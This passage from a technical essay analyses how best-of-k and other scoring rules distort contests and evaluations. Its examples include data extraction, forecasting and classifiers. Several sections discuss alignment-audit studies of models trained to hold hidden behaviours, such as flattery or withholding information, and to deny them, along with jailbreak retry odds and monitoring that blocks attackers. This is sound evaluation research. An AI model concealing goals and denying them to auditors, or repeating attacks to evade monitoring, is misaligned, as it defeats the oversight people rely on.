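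The organisers chose a limit of 100 errors because existing methods recovered about 35% of the passages by that point, which left room for improvement. The exact number matters less than the ordering by confidence, which rewards entrants for knowing which of their guesses are right. *Ethicist* (2023), a paper on the same task, reports both overall recall and recall at 100 errors. Better confidence estimates raise recall at 100 errors even when the guesses don't change.

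Whether the limit is realistic depends on what the attacker is looking for. An attacker who extracts several possible passwords can try them all, but one who extracts ten versions of a medical record may not know which to believe, in which case the wrong versions make the right one less valuable.

### Audits that accept any of several guesses

In an alignment audit, an investigator tries to discover whether a model has hidden goals or habits. To test an investigator, researchers train a model to behave in a particular way and deny doing so, then see whether the investigator can name the behaviour.

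Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each behaviour in four different ways. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version. After the investigator had written 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten predictions. The audit succeeded if a language model judge decided that any of the ten described the real behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

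With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool, which used another model to write large batches of varied text for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The worst tool, which altered the audited model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered it to 22.3%. The main text gives only these any-of-ten figures, not how often the investigator's first choice or the most common prediction across the 16 audits was right.

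The authors argue that ten predictions are useful because it is easy to verify whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. If so, a person given the ten predictions could test each one on the model. But the investigator could do the same before submitting, and its best single prediction should then succeed almost as often as all ten. A first-choice score would show whether it does. One of the authors' examples gives some reason to doubt that it would. A model had been trained to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and investigators misread this as sycophancy even though they had summaries that described it directly.

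*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) allowed different numbers of guesses for different secrets. The investigator had one guess at a secret word, one at whether a model believed its user was male or female, and five at a hidden instruction, such as to reply in Polish. GPT-4 rated how similar each of the five was to the true instruction, and only the highest rating counted. The investigator got extra guesses because an instruction of several words is harder to guess than a single word. That is a good reason to give partial credit, but it doesn't explain why the four worse guesses should carry no penalty.

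The best techniques had success rates above 90% for both the user's gender and the hidden instruction, but these figures aren't directly comparable. Random guessing would get the gender right 50% of the time. The test used 20 instructions, so someone who knew the list could submit the same five every time and include the right one in 25% of cases, with partial credit in some of the others. The investigator didn't have the list, so it would probably have scored lower by guessing.

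*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses a stricter test. The auditor reads a transcript and either writes one short description of the model's hidden quirk or concludes that there isn't one. A judge then grades any description as exact, partial or wrong. The partial grade helps identify which part of a quirk auditors miss. For example, when a model cared about animal welfare and withheld information from users who might harm animals, auditors typically noticed the concern for animals but missed the withholding.

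The same study also tested the auditor on an ordinary Llama model with no quirk. Under two of the prompts given to the model, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no quirk in 49% and 53% of cases. Under a third prompt, which forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor did so in only 8% of cases. It typically claimed instead that the model was secretly trying to maximise user engagement.

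An audit test that always asks for ten predictions can't reveal whether a method favours coverage over accuracy. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, and nine false accusations don't lower the score if the tenth is right. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten, and the model might have no hidden behaviour.

### An investigator without access to the model

These success rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the investigator would succeed if it never saw the model. If people only ever trained ten hidden behaviours into models, an investigator could submit all ten and be right every time without examining the model.

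AuditBench has only 14 behaviours, so someone who knew the list could submit the same ten guesses for every model and succeed in 10/14 of audits, or 71%, compared with 58.0% for the best tool. An investigator that had to think of the behaviours itself would do worse, but how much worse is unclear. Some behaviours, such as flattery and invented citations, are well-known faults of language models that many people would include in a list of ten. Others would be very hard to guess, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company.

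A control without access to the model would settle this cheaply. The same investigator would receive the same instructions but no model to question, submit ten predictions, and face the same judge. Suppose these blind predictions succeed at rate g. Suppose also that an investigator with access learns the answer from the model in a share d of audits, and does no better or worse than blind guessing in the rest. Its success rate is then S = d + (1 − d)g, so

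$$d=\frac{S-g}{1-g}$$

| Investigator's tools | Reported success | Learned from the model if g = 10% | If g = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and honesty steering (worst) | 22.3% | 14% | 3% |
| Chat only | 35.5% | 28% | 19% |
| Chat and batches of text completions (best) | 58.0% | 53% | 48% |

The blind rates are hypothetical, but they show that the missing control affects comparisons as well as absolute success rates. The best tool's reported success rate is 1.6 times that of chat alone. If the blind rate were 20%, the tool would have found the answer from the model about 2.5 times as often as chat alone.

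The published results give some idea of how high the blind rate could be. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models to audit and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups have the same 14 behaviours, so blind guessing would work equally well on each. If it succeeded 40% of the time, an investigator could have done much better on the hard group by ignoring the models. This suggests a blind rate well below 40%, but doesn't prove it, because access to the models can also mislead investigators, and some tools led them to look for problems that the models didn't have.

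Results for individual behaviours are stronger evidence that access helped. In one group of models, the investigator identified scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with only chat, but in 15 of 16 with either of two other tools. It could guess blindly equally well in all these audits, so guessing can't explain the difference. AuditBench's comparisons between tools are therefore more reliable than its overall success rates. The comparisons could still favour a tool that merely made the ten predictions more varied, and first-choice scores would help to rule that out.

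Cywiński and colleagues ran a related control. Some of their techniques gave the investigator information from inside the secret-keeping model. The same kind of information from the original model, before it had learned the secret, mostly didn't help and sometimes made things worse. This is good evidence that the useful information came from the secret-keeping model. But the control doesn't measure blind guessing, because the investigator could still read a conversation with the secret-keeping model. Their baseline for direct questions comes closer, since the investigator saw only the model's reply, and a refusal contained no information about the secret.

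### Attackers who can keep trying

Robustness tests measure how easily someone can make a model break its rules. It usually makes sense to count an attack as successful if any of k attempts succeeds, because the attacker can often tell whether an attempt worked, may need only one that does, and loses little by failing. The success rate of a single attempt therefore understates the developer's risk. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred.

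Real attempts are rarely independent, so developers need to measure the success rate at several values of k instead of extrapolating from one. For example, *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge* (2023) reports the share of 100 memorised passages that its method recovered with different numbers of attempts per passage. The last column shows the share expected if every attempt at every passage had an independent 28% chance of success.

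| Attempts per passage | Share recovered | Share if all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 10 | 58% | 96% |
| 100 | 69% | almost 100% |

A single attempt per passage would have missed more than half of what the attacker could recover in a hundred attempts. But extrapolating from the single-attempt figure would have greatly overestimated recovery in ten attempts, because some passages were easy to recover and others almost impossible. Similar variation among the mathematics problems made pass@8 lower than a model's average accuracy suggested.

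Models with the same single-attempt rate can therefore pose very different risks. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of complying with each of 100 forbidden requests, and another always complies with one of them and refuses the rest. Both have an average single-attempt compliance rate of 1%. After a hundred attempts at each request, the first will have complied at least once with about 63 of them, and the second with only one. The second model has one specific fault to repair, while the first has a general weakness that people can exploit by repeating their requests.

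The appropriate k depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody stops them. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and a the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker blocked. If there is no other limit on the number of attempts, the chance of succeeding before being blocked is

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)a}$$

If s is 1%, this probability is 50% when the developer blocks the attacker after 1% of failures, and 9% when the developer does so after 10%. Monitoring therefore has much the same effect as the limit on errors in the data-extraction contest, because both penalize wrong attempts. A test that allows a hundred attempts without penalty is a better guide to the risk from a model that users run privately than from one behind a closely monitored service.

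Any-success scoring can also overstate the danger when attackers can't recognise success. An attacker can usually tell whether a model has refused, but often can't tell whether its answer to a difficult technical question is correct. An attacker with ten conflicting answers and no way to test them is in much the same position as a defender with twenty candidate triggers, so the accuracy of a typical answer matters more than whether one of the ten is right.

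## Scoring rules that reward accuracy again, and what each costs

When nobody can check the guesses without the answer key, the organiser needs a rule that rewards contestants for knowing which answers are most likely. The four possible answers from the earlier example can quickly test any such rule: A (probability 0.30), its near-duplicate A′ (0.26), B (0.24) and C (0.20). Best-of-3 scoring led the contestant to leave out A′, the second most likely answer.

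### Charging for extra guesses

An organiser can subtract a fixed penalty for every guess after the first. Once A is on the list, B adds 0.216 to the expected score, C then adds 0.180, and A′ adds only 0.026. With a penalty of 0.2, the contestant stops after B. The list still skips A′, because the penalty changes only how many guesses are worth making. The contestant lists guesses in order of probability again only if the organiser also drops partial credit. The four guesses then add 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20, so with a penalty of 0.25 the contestant submits only A and A′.

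The charge also makes the generic answer M, which is moderately similar to all four truths, more attractive.

| Charge per extra guess | Best list without M | Best list if M is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A, B, C, A′ | A, B, C, A′ |
| 0.10 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 0.19 | A, B | M, A |
| 0.20 | A, B | M |
| 0.25 | A | M |

With a charge of 0.2, M alone scores 0.600 and the pair A and B scores 0.594. Contestants therefore score higher by giving one vague answer instead of two specific ones, and the organiser learns less. They can also avoid the charge by putting several answers into one response, unless the similarity measure penalises that.

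The natural penalty for each guess is proportional to the effort a user would spend investigating one more wrong guess. If a question has ten true answers, the first ten guesses should carry no penalty. Otherwise, the rule penalizes contestants who found all ten.

### Averaging over the guesses

Scoring the average of the k guesses instead of the maximum removes any reason to vary them. Each guess is scored by its own expected similarity, which is 0.578 for A, 0.574 for A′, 0.316 for B and 0.280 for C. The best list is k copies of A, or of M if it is allowed, since M scores 0.600. If duplicates were banned, competitors would just submit k slight rewordings of the same answer.

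The same thing happens with forecasts of continuous quantities. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, studied traffic simulators that include random variation, so that repeated runs give different paths for the same car. Researchers often tune such a simulator by minimising the average squared error of its runs. For a single number, the expected value of that error is

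$$(\mu-\mu_0)^2+\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the simulated runs, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those of real drivers. The tuner can't change σ₀, so the best choice is μ = μ₀ and σ = 0. The simulator then predicts the average driver every time, even if real drivers vary widely.

Keeping only the closest run has the opposite problem, and the answer depends on the number of runs. In a simplified case with bell-shaped distributions, Zhou and colleagues find that the best spread approaches σ₀√(1 + 2/K) as the number of runs grows, where K is the number of time steps. That is 73% too wide for one step and 1% too wide for a hundred. (Thiede and Brahma's figure of 41% for one dimension was for plain distance, and squared distance exaggerates the spread more.)

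Averaging penalises contestants on questions with several true answers, because a guess that matches one of them gets little credit for the rest. The organiser could compare each guess only with its nearest true answer, but then k copies of one true answer would get full marks. A two-sided Chamfer score, which averages this measure with the best-of-k score, still scores a list of all four candidates in the four-candidate example above A alone, at 0.72 to 0.58.

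### Publishing the first answer's score as well

An organiser can keep the best-of-k score but also ask contestants to rank their guesses, and report how the first guess does alone. The list A, B, C has an expected best similarity of 0.974, while its first answer has an expected similarity of 0.578 and a 30% chance of being exactly right. The gap between 0.974 and 30% shows how much of the score depends on somebody else choosing the right guess.

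Argoverse 2, a collection of recorded driving scenes with a public forecasting contest, does something similar. The contest accepts up to six paths, ranked by confidence, and reports errors both for the top path and for the best of six, according to *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (2024). Single-path errors can be large. *Argoverse 2* (2023) reports that on the first Argoverse dataset, a constant-velocity model had an endpoint error of 7.89 metres with one path, and a method that looked up similar past drives had 8.12.

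This remedy takes almost no extra work to run. However, the organiser no longer has a single winner, and merging the columns into one number means deciding again how much coverage is worth. Contestants can game separate columns by training a different model for each, so both numbers should come from the same submission. The first answer also needs exact-match scoring, or at least a measure that gives random guesses a low score, because under partial credit the best first answer in the example is M.

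### Making contestants state probabilities

Argoverse 2 ranks entries by a score that uses the stated confidence. Brier-minFDE, as *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) defines it, is

$$\text{minFDE}+(1-p)^2$$

where p is the probability that the contestant gave to the path with the closest endpoint. A contestant who has a good path among the six but gives it a probability of 0.1 pays a penalty of 0.81. The penalty is a pure number added to a distance in metres, so the worst possible misjudgement costs as much as one metre of error. Nothing in the formula justifies that exchange rate.

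The name comes from the Brier score, which is proper, like the rule in the basketball contest. But the penalty omits the part of the Brier score that adds the squares of the probabilities given to the other options. Without them, the rule is proper for two guesses but not for three or more.

To see this, let wᵢ be the contestant's belief that guess i will turn out to be the closest. They choose probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise the sum of wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)². At the minimum, wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the same for every guess in use, so

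$$p_i=1-\frac{\lambda}{w_i}$$

where λ makes the total 1. For the list A, B, C, the beliefs are 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20, since A is closest if the truth is A or A′. The best report is 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The contestant exaggerates the leading guess and nearly writes off the last one.

Exaggerating lowers the expected penalty only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.365. A bigger concern is that readers may mistake the stated confidence for the probability that A is right. Even an honest 0.56 is the probability that A is the *closest guess on the list*, while the probability that A is right is 0.30. The score also still favors B over A′ as the second guess. When the same penalty is subtracted from the best similarity, A and B together score 0.61, adding C leaves the score at 0.61, and A and A′ score only 0.41.

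### Precision, and how contestants adapt to it

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has a similar forecasting contest with a different main score, which *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) describes. The software draws a window around the true endpoint. The most confident guess inside the window counts as a hit, and every guess outside it counts as a false alarm. The software then sorts all guesses across the dataset by confidence and measures how precision falls down the list. The stricter version of the score, mAP, also counts extra guesses inside the window as false alarms, while Waymo's version, soft mAP, ignores them.

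This rule penalises confident errors, but a wrong guess at the bottom of the ranking barely lowers the score because precision further up the list stays the same, so contestants can still fill every slot. If A and A′ fall in the same window, the best list is again A, B and C, since a second guess in that window adds nothing.

Knoche and colleagues show how closely entrants have adapted to each contest. On Waymo, entrants commonly generate 64 paths and delete those close to a more confident one. Some teams vary the deletion distance with the length of the predicted path, which approximates how Waymo's windows grow with speed. Another model uses the scoring windows themselves in training. On Argoverse 2, many models train directly on the distance to the closest of six paths, and their paths cluster. Methods that improve the score in one contest typically worsen it in the other, and some papers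 train a separate model for each.

Knoche and colleagues propose training a model only to predict the distribution of futures, then computing the best list for each score during evaluation. One model trained this way got the best results on all of Waymo's metrics. If the organiser computed the lists for everyone, skill at building them would no longer affect the rankings. This would disadvantage teams whose models can't provide a usable distribution. When Knoche and colleagues applied the method to QCNet, a strong existing model, its distance-based results showed that its predicted distribution didn't match its errors.

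An error limit, as in the data-extraction contest, also ranks guesses across questions. It restores the order A, A′, B, C when matching is exact. But it gives contestants a reason to use their permitted errors on easy questions and skip the hard ones, which the organiser may have most wanted to learn about.

Another way to penalise bad extra guesses is to test whether each one could be true. *CRITERIA* (Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli, 2023) checked whether each predicted path stays on the road, follows the direction of the lane, and has normal acceleration. The model with the lowest best-of-k error did not rank first for either diversity or share of acceptable paths, while the model with the highest error ranked high on both. In the example, a test like this would remove M, which can never be correct, but keep A, B and C. Someone has to write the test, which is much easier for roads than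 for sentences.

### Discounts for longer sets

Researchers who study classifiers with set-valued output have faced the same trade-off for years. Such a classifier may answer "flu or a cold" when it can't tell which. Discounted accuracy assigns a score of 1/m to a set of m answers if the set contains the truth, and 0 otherwise.

*Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) shows what discounted accuracy misses with an example of two doctors. One picks at random between two diagnoses, and the other always names both. Each has an expected discounted accuracy of 1/2, but most patients would prefer the second doctor, who admits to not knowing.

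Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, derived a score that can be adjusted for how much the user dislikes variable results. In the usual versions, a set of two guesses that includes the right answer earns 0.65 or 0.80 instead of 0.50. A parabola through (0, 0), (0.5, 0.65 or 0.80) and (1, 1) gives the scores for longer sets.

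| Set | Chance that it contains the truth | Plain discount | Set of two earns 0.65 | Set of two earns 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| A, A′ | 0.56 | 0.280 | 0.364 | 0.448 |
| A, A′, B | 0.80 | 0.267 | 0.373 | 0.480 |
| A, A′, B, C | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.475 |

The plain discount always favours a single answer. The other two favour A, A′ and B, the three most likely answers, so this remedy again rewards choosing answers in order of probability. To find the best set, the contestant only has to sort the answers by probability and try each list length. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) confirms that this is fast even with many possible answers.

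These scores have two drawbacks. They use exact match, so a set that contains only A scores zero when the truth is A′, even though A and A′ may be wordings of the same phrase. The organiser must also decide how much credit to give for caution, and *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes asking users a series of questions to find out. A generous setting is easy to exploit. On yes-or-no questions, a contestant who always answers "yes or no" scores 0.80 without reading them, while one who commits to an answer and is right 75% of the time scores 0.75.

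### A score that is highest for honest beliefs

It is possible to keep partial credit and still make honesty the best policy. The kernel score rewards guesses for being similar to the truth and charges them for being similar to each other:

$$\text{score}(X,y)=\text{mean sim}(X,y)-\tfrac12\,\text{mean sim}(X,X')$$

The first mean runs over all guesses and the second over all pairs of guesses, including each guess paired with itself. The first term alone would lead entrants to submit k copies of one answer, as averaging did, but the second term penalizes copies.

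Let pᵢ be the contestant's belief in answer i, qᵢ the share of the guesses that are answer i, and sᵢⱼ the similarity between answers i and j. The expected score is

$$\sum_{i,j}p_iq_js_{ij}-\frac12\sum_{i,j}q_iq_js_{ij}$$

If the similarity is symmetric, so that sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ, one can complete the square and get

$$\frac12\sum_{i,j}p_ip_js_{ij}-\frac12\sum_{i,j}(p_i-q_i)(p_j-q_j)s_{ij}$$

The contestant controls only the last sum, which is zero when q = p. If the similarity measure is positive definite, any other q lowers the score. Positive definite means that a sum of this form, with any numbers in place of pᵢ − qᵢ, is positive unless all the numbers are zero. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) gives a slightly weaker condition, which is exact for a finite set of answers. The sum needs to be positive only for numbers that add up to zero, as differences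 between two sets of probabilities always do. With exact match as the similarity, the rule is equivalent to the full Brier score, as *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) notes.

The similarities in the example are positive definite, even with M included.

| How the guesses are divided | Mean similarity to the truth | Half the mean similarity among guesses | Kernel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 0.578 | 0.500 | 0.078 |
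| All M | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| A and A′ equally | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.101 |
| A and B equally | 0.447 | 0.275 | 0.172 |
| A, B and C equally | 0.391 | 0.200 | 0.191 |
| In proportion to beliefs | 0.454 | 0.227 | 0.227 |

A contestant with twenty slots can come very close to the last row by submitting six copies of A, five each of A′ and B, and four of C. Short lists can't match the contestant's beliefs so well. The best list of three guesses is A, A′ and B, the three likeliest, but the best list of two is M and A. Letting contestants attach a probability to each guess is therefore better than making them repeat guesses.

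#### Why BLEU doesn't qualify

BLEU isn't symmetric. The guess about the north gate in the earlier example scored 0.54. Swapping the guess and the truth gives 0.52, because the brevity penalty disappears and the precisions fall. Averaging the two scores would make the measure symmetric, but wouldn't guarantee that it is positive definite.

Without that property, the kernel score can reward a generic answer. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be Y or Z, which have similarity 0 to each other, and a generic answer X has similarity 0.8 to both. Honest guesses, split evenly between Y and Z, score 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, while a list containing only X scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30.

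Measures based on dot products avoid this. The cosine between two embeddings does so only in a weaker sense, because no list scores higher than honest beliefs but some may tie with them. The score depends only on the list's average embedding, so contestants can still look for odd strings that produce the right average. The advantage of answering honestly may also be very small. If random pairs of true answers have an average cosine of 0.7, a contestant who honestly spreads guesses across them scores 0.350, while one who submits only an answer at the exact centre scores 0.337. A contestant who knows the truth scores 0.500.

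In forecasting, the usual version is the energy score, which replaces similarity with distance and reverses the sign, so that lower is better. Zhou and colleagues found that it gave better predictions of held-out driving than the other simulation-based scores they tried, though the simulated range was still too narrow. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting where wild animals will go, uses the energy score because it needs only a sample of guesses, not a formula for their probabilities. One drawback of these scores is that most people learn much less from "0.227" than from "right 30% of the time".

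### Fair scores for randomly drawn guesses

A weather centre typically runs its model many times with slightly different starting conditions and treats the results, called an ensemble, as random draws from its forecast distribution. The kernel score compares each draw with itself as well as with the others, and each self-comparison has similarity 1. In a small ensemble, this overstates how alike draws from the distribution are, so the score favours distributions that are too narrow.

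Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calculated how much. Suppose an event has a 25% chance of happening, and each member of the ensemble says yes or no. Under the ordinary Brier score, the best strategy with two members is to draw "yes" with probability 0. With four members the best probability is 0.17, and with eight it is 0.21. A fair score is one whose expected value is best when the members come from the same distribution as the truth. For the kernel score, the correction is to leave out the self-comparisons:

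$$\frac1k\sum_i\text{sim}(x_i,y)-\frac{1}{2k(k-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\text{sim}(x_i,x_j)$$

The expected score of independent draws is then the same for every k ≥ 2, and contestants maximise it by drawing from their true beliefs. With k = 1 there are no pairs to compare, and Ferro shows that no useful fair score exists.

But fairness applies only if the guesses are random draws. Ferro points out that no scoring rule can make random sampling a forecaster's best choice, because the forecaster can always work out which list has the highest expected score and submit that. In the four-candidate example, three random draws score 0.227 on average under the fair rule. The hand-picked list A, B, C, which best-of-3 scoring also rewarded, scores 0.341, more than any other list of three. An organiser who wants to use a fair score should therefore receive the program and draw the guesses from it, while one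 who receives finished lists should keep the self-comparisons in. According to *Ensemble forecasts*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, the package also scores the list as issued by default, because whoever makes a decision has only that list to go on.

Recent weather models use a fair version of the CRPS in training. The CRPS is the energy score for a single number, such as a temperature. *Swift* (2025), for example, produces each forecast from fresh random noise and uses a fair CRPS to calibrate its forecasts.

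*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (Roberts, 2026) shows that a fair CRPS can reward unreliable forecasts when ensemble members depend on each other. Roberts, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, used a fair CRPS to train neural networks to correct the centre's forecasts of weekly temperature. One network adjusted all members of an ensemble together. Trained on nine members, it scored slightly better than a network that handled each member separately, but its forecasts were about 20% more spread out than their errors justified. Trained on three members, it scored much better still, but the spread was 2.8 times the error. The network had learned to choose the members as a set instead of drawing each one independently. Its better score with nine members did not carry over to ensembles of a hundred, while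 the network that treated members separately stayed reliable at every size.

Fair scores can also leave one wild guess unpenalized. If nineteen of twenty guesses are exactly right and the last is absurd, the score is 1/2, the same as for twenty correct guesses. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* (2026) describes the usual fix for the CRPS, an "almost fair" score that gives up some fairness by mixing in a little of the ordinary CRPS.

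### Checks to run before launch

Whichever rule an organiser chooses, a few cheap tests can reveal most of these problems before anybody enters.

The most important baseline is the score of random answers submitted with the full number of guesses. These answers should resemble real ones, so the answers to other questions are a good source. In the trojan contest, random sentences in the style of the known triggers scored 0.14 to 0.17, while random characters would have made the chance floor look close to zero.

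Next, the organiser should submit the same answer to every question. A short search over the practice data should pick the text with the highest average similarity to the answers, which is closer to what contestants will do than making one up. If the rules allow k guesses, the organiser should also use the greedy method to build a list of k guesses and submit that list for every question. If either entry comes near the expected winning score, that is a reason to change the similarity measure, since no rule about the number of guesses will help.

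To test how much a scoring rule rewards coverage, the organiser can take a reasonable program's k likeliest answers, remove near-duplicates, and fill the empty slots with the next candidates. The program's predictions are unchanged, so any gain comes from the choice of which answers to submit. In the four-candidate example, replacing A, A′ and B with A, B and C raises the best-of-3 score from 0.820 to 0.974. If the gain is larger than the differences the organiser expects between teams, how teams choose their lists will probably decide the contest.

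*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that best-of-k errors become deceptively low as k grows. Plotting the score against k for both real programs and random answers helps to choose k. At a good k, the real programs still score well above random answers and keep roughly the order they had at k = 1. The pedestrian models tested in Tartu would have failed this test at k = 10, because their ranking reversed between one path and ten.

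Finally, the organiser can publish a chance-corrected score:

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{chance floor}}{1-\text{chance floor}}$$

The corrected score is 0 for an entry that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The winning recall of 0.167 in the trojan contest becomes 0.03 if the floor is 0.14, and slightly negative if it is 0.17. The correction doesn't change which list a contestant should submit, because it only shifts and rescales the scores. A weak baseline can easily make an entry look better than it is. Jolliffe and Stephenson compared reference forecasts for weather ensembles and note that under one published choice, some random forecasts still have expected scores above zero. The floor should therefore be the highest score that any uninformed entry achieved, at the same k and with the same software as the contest.
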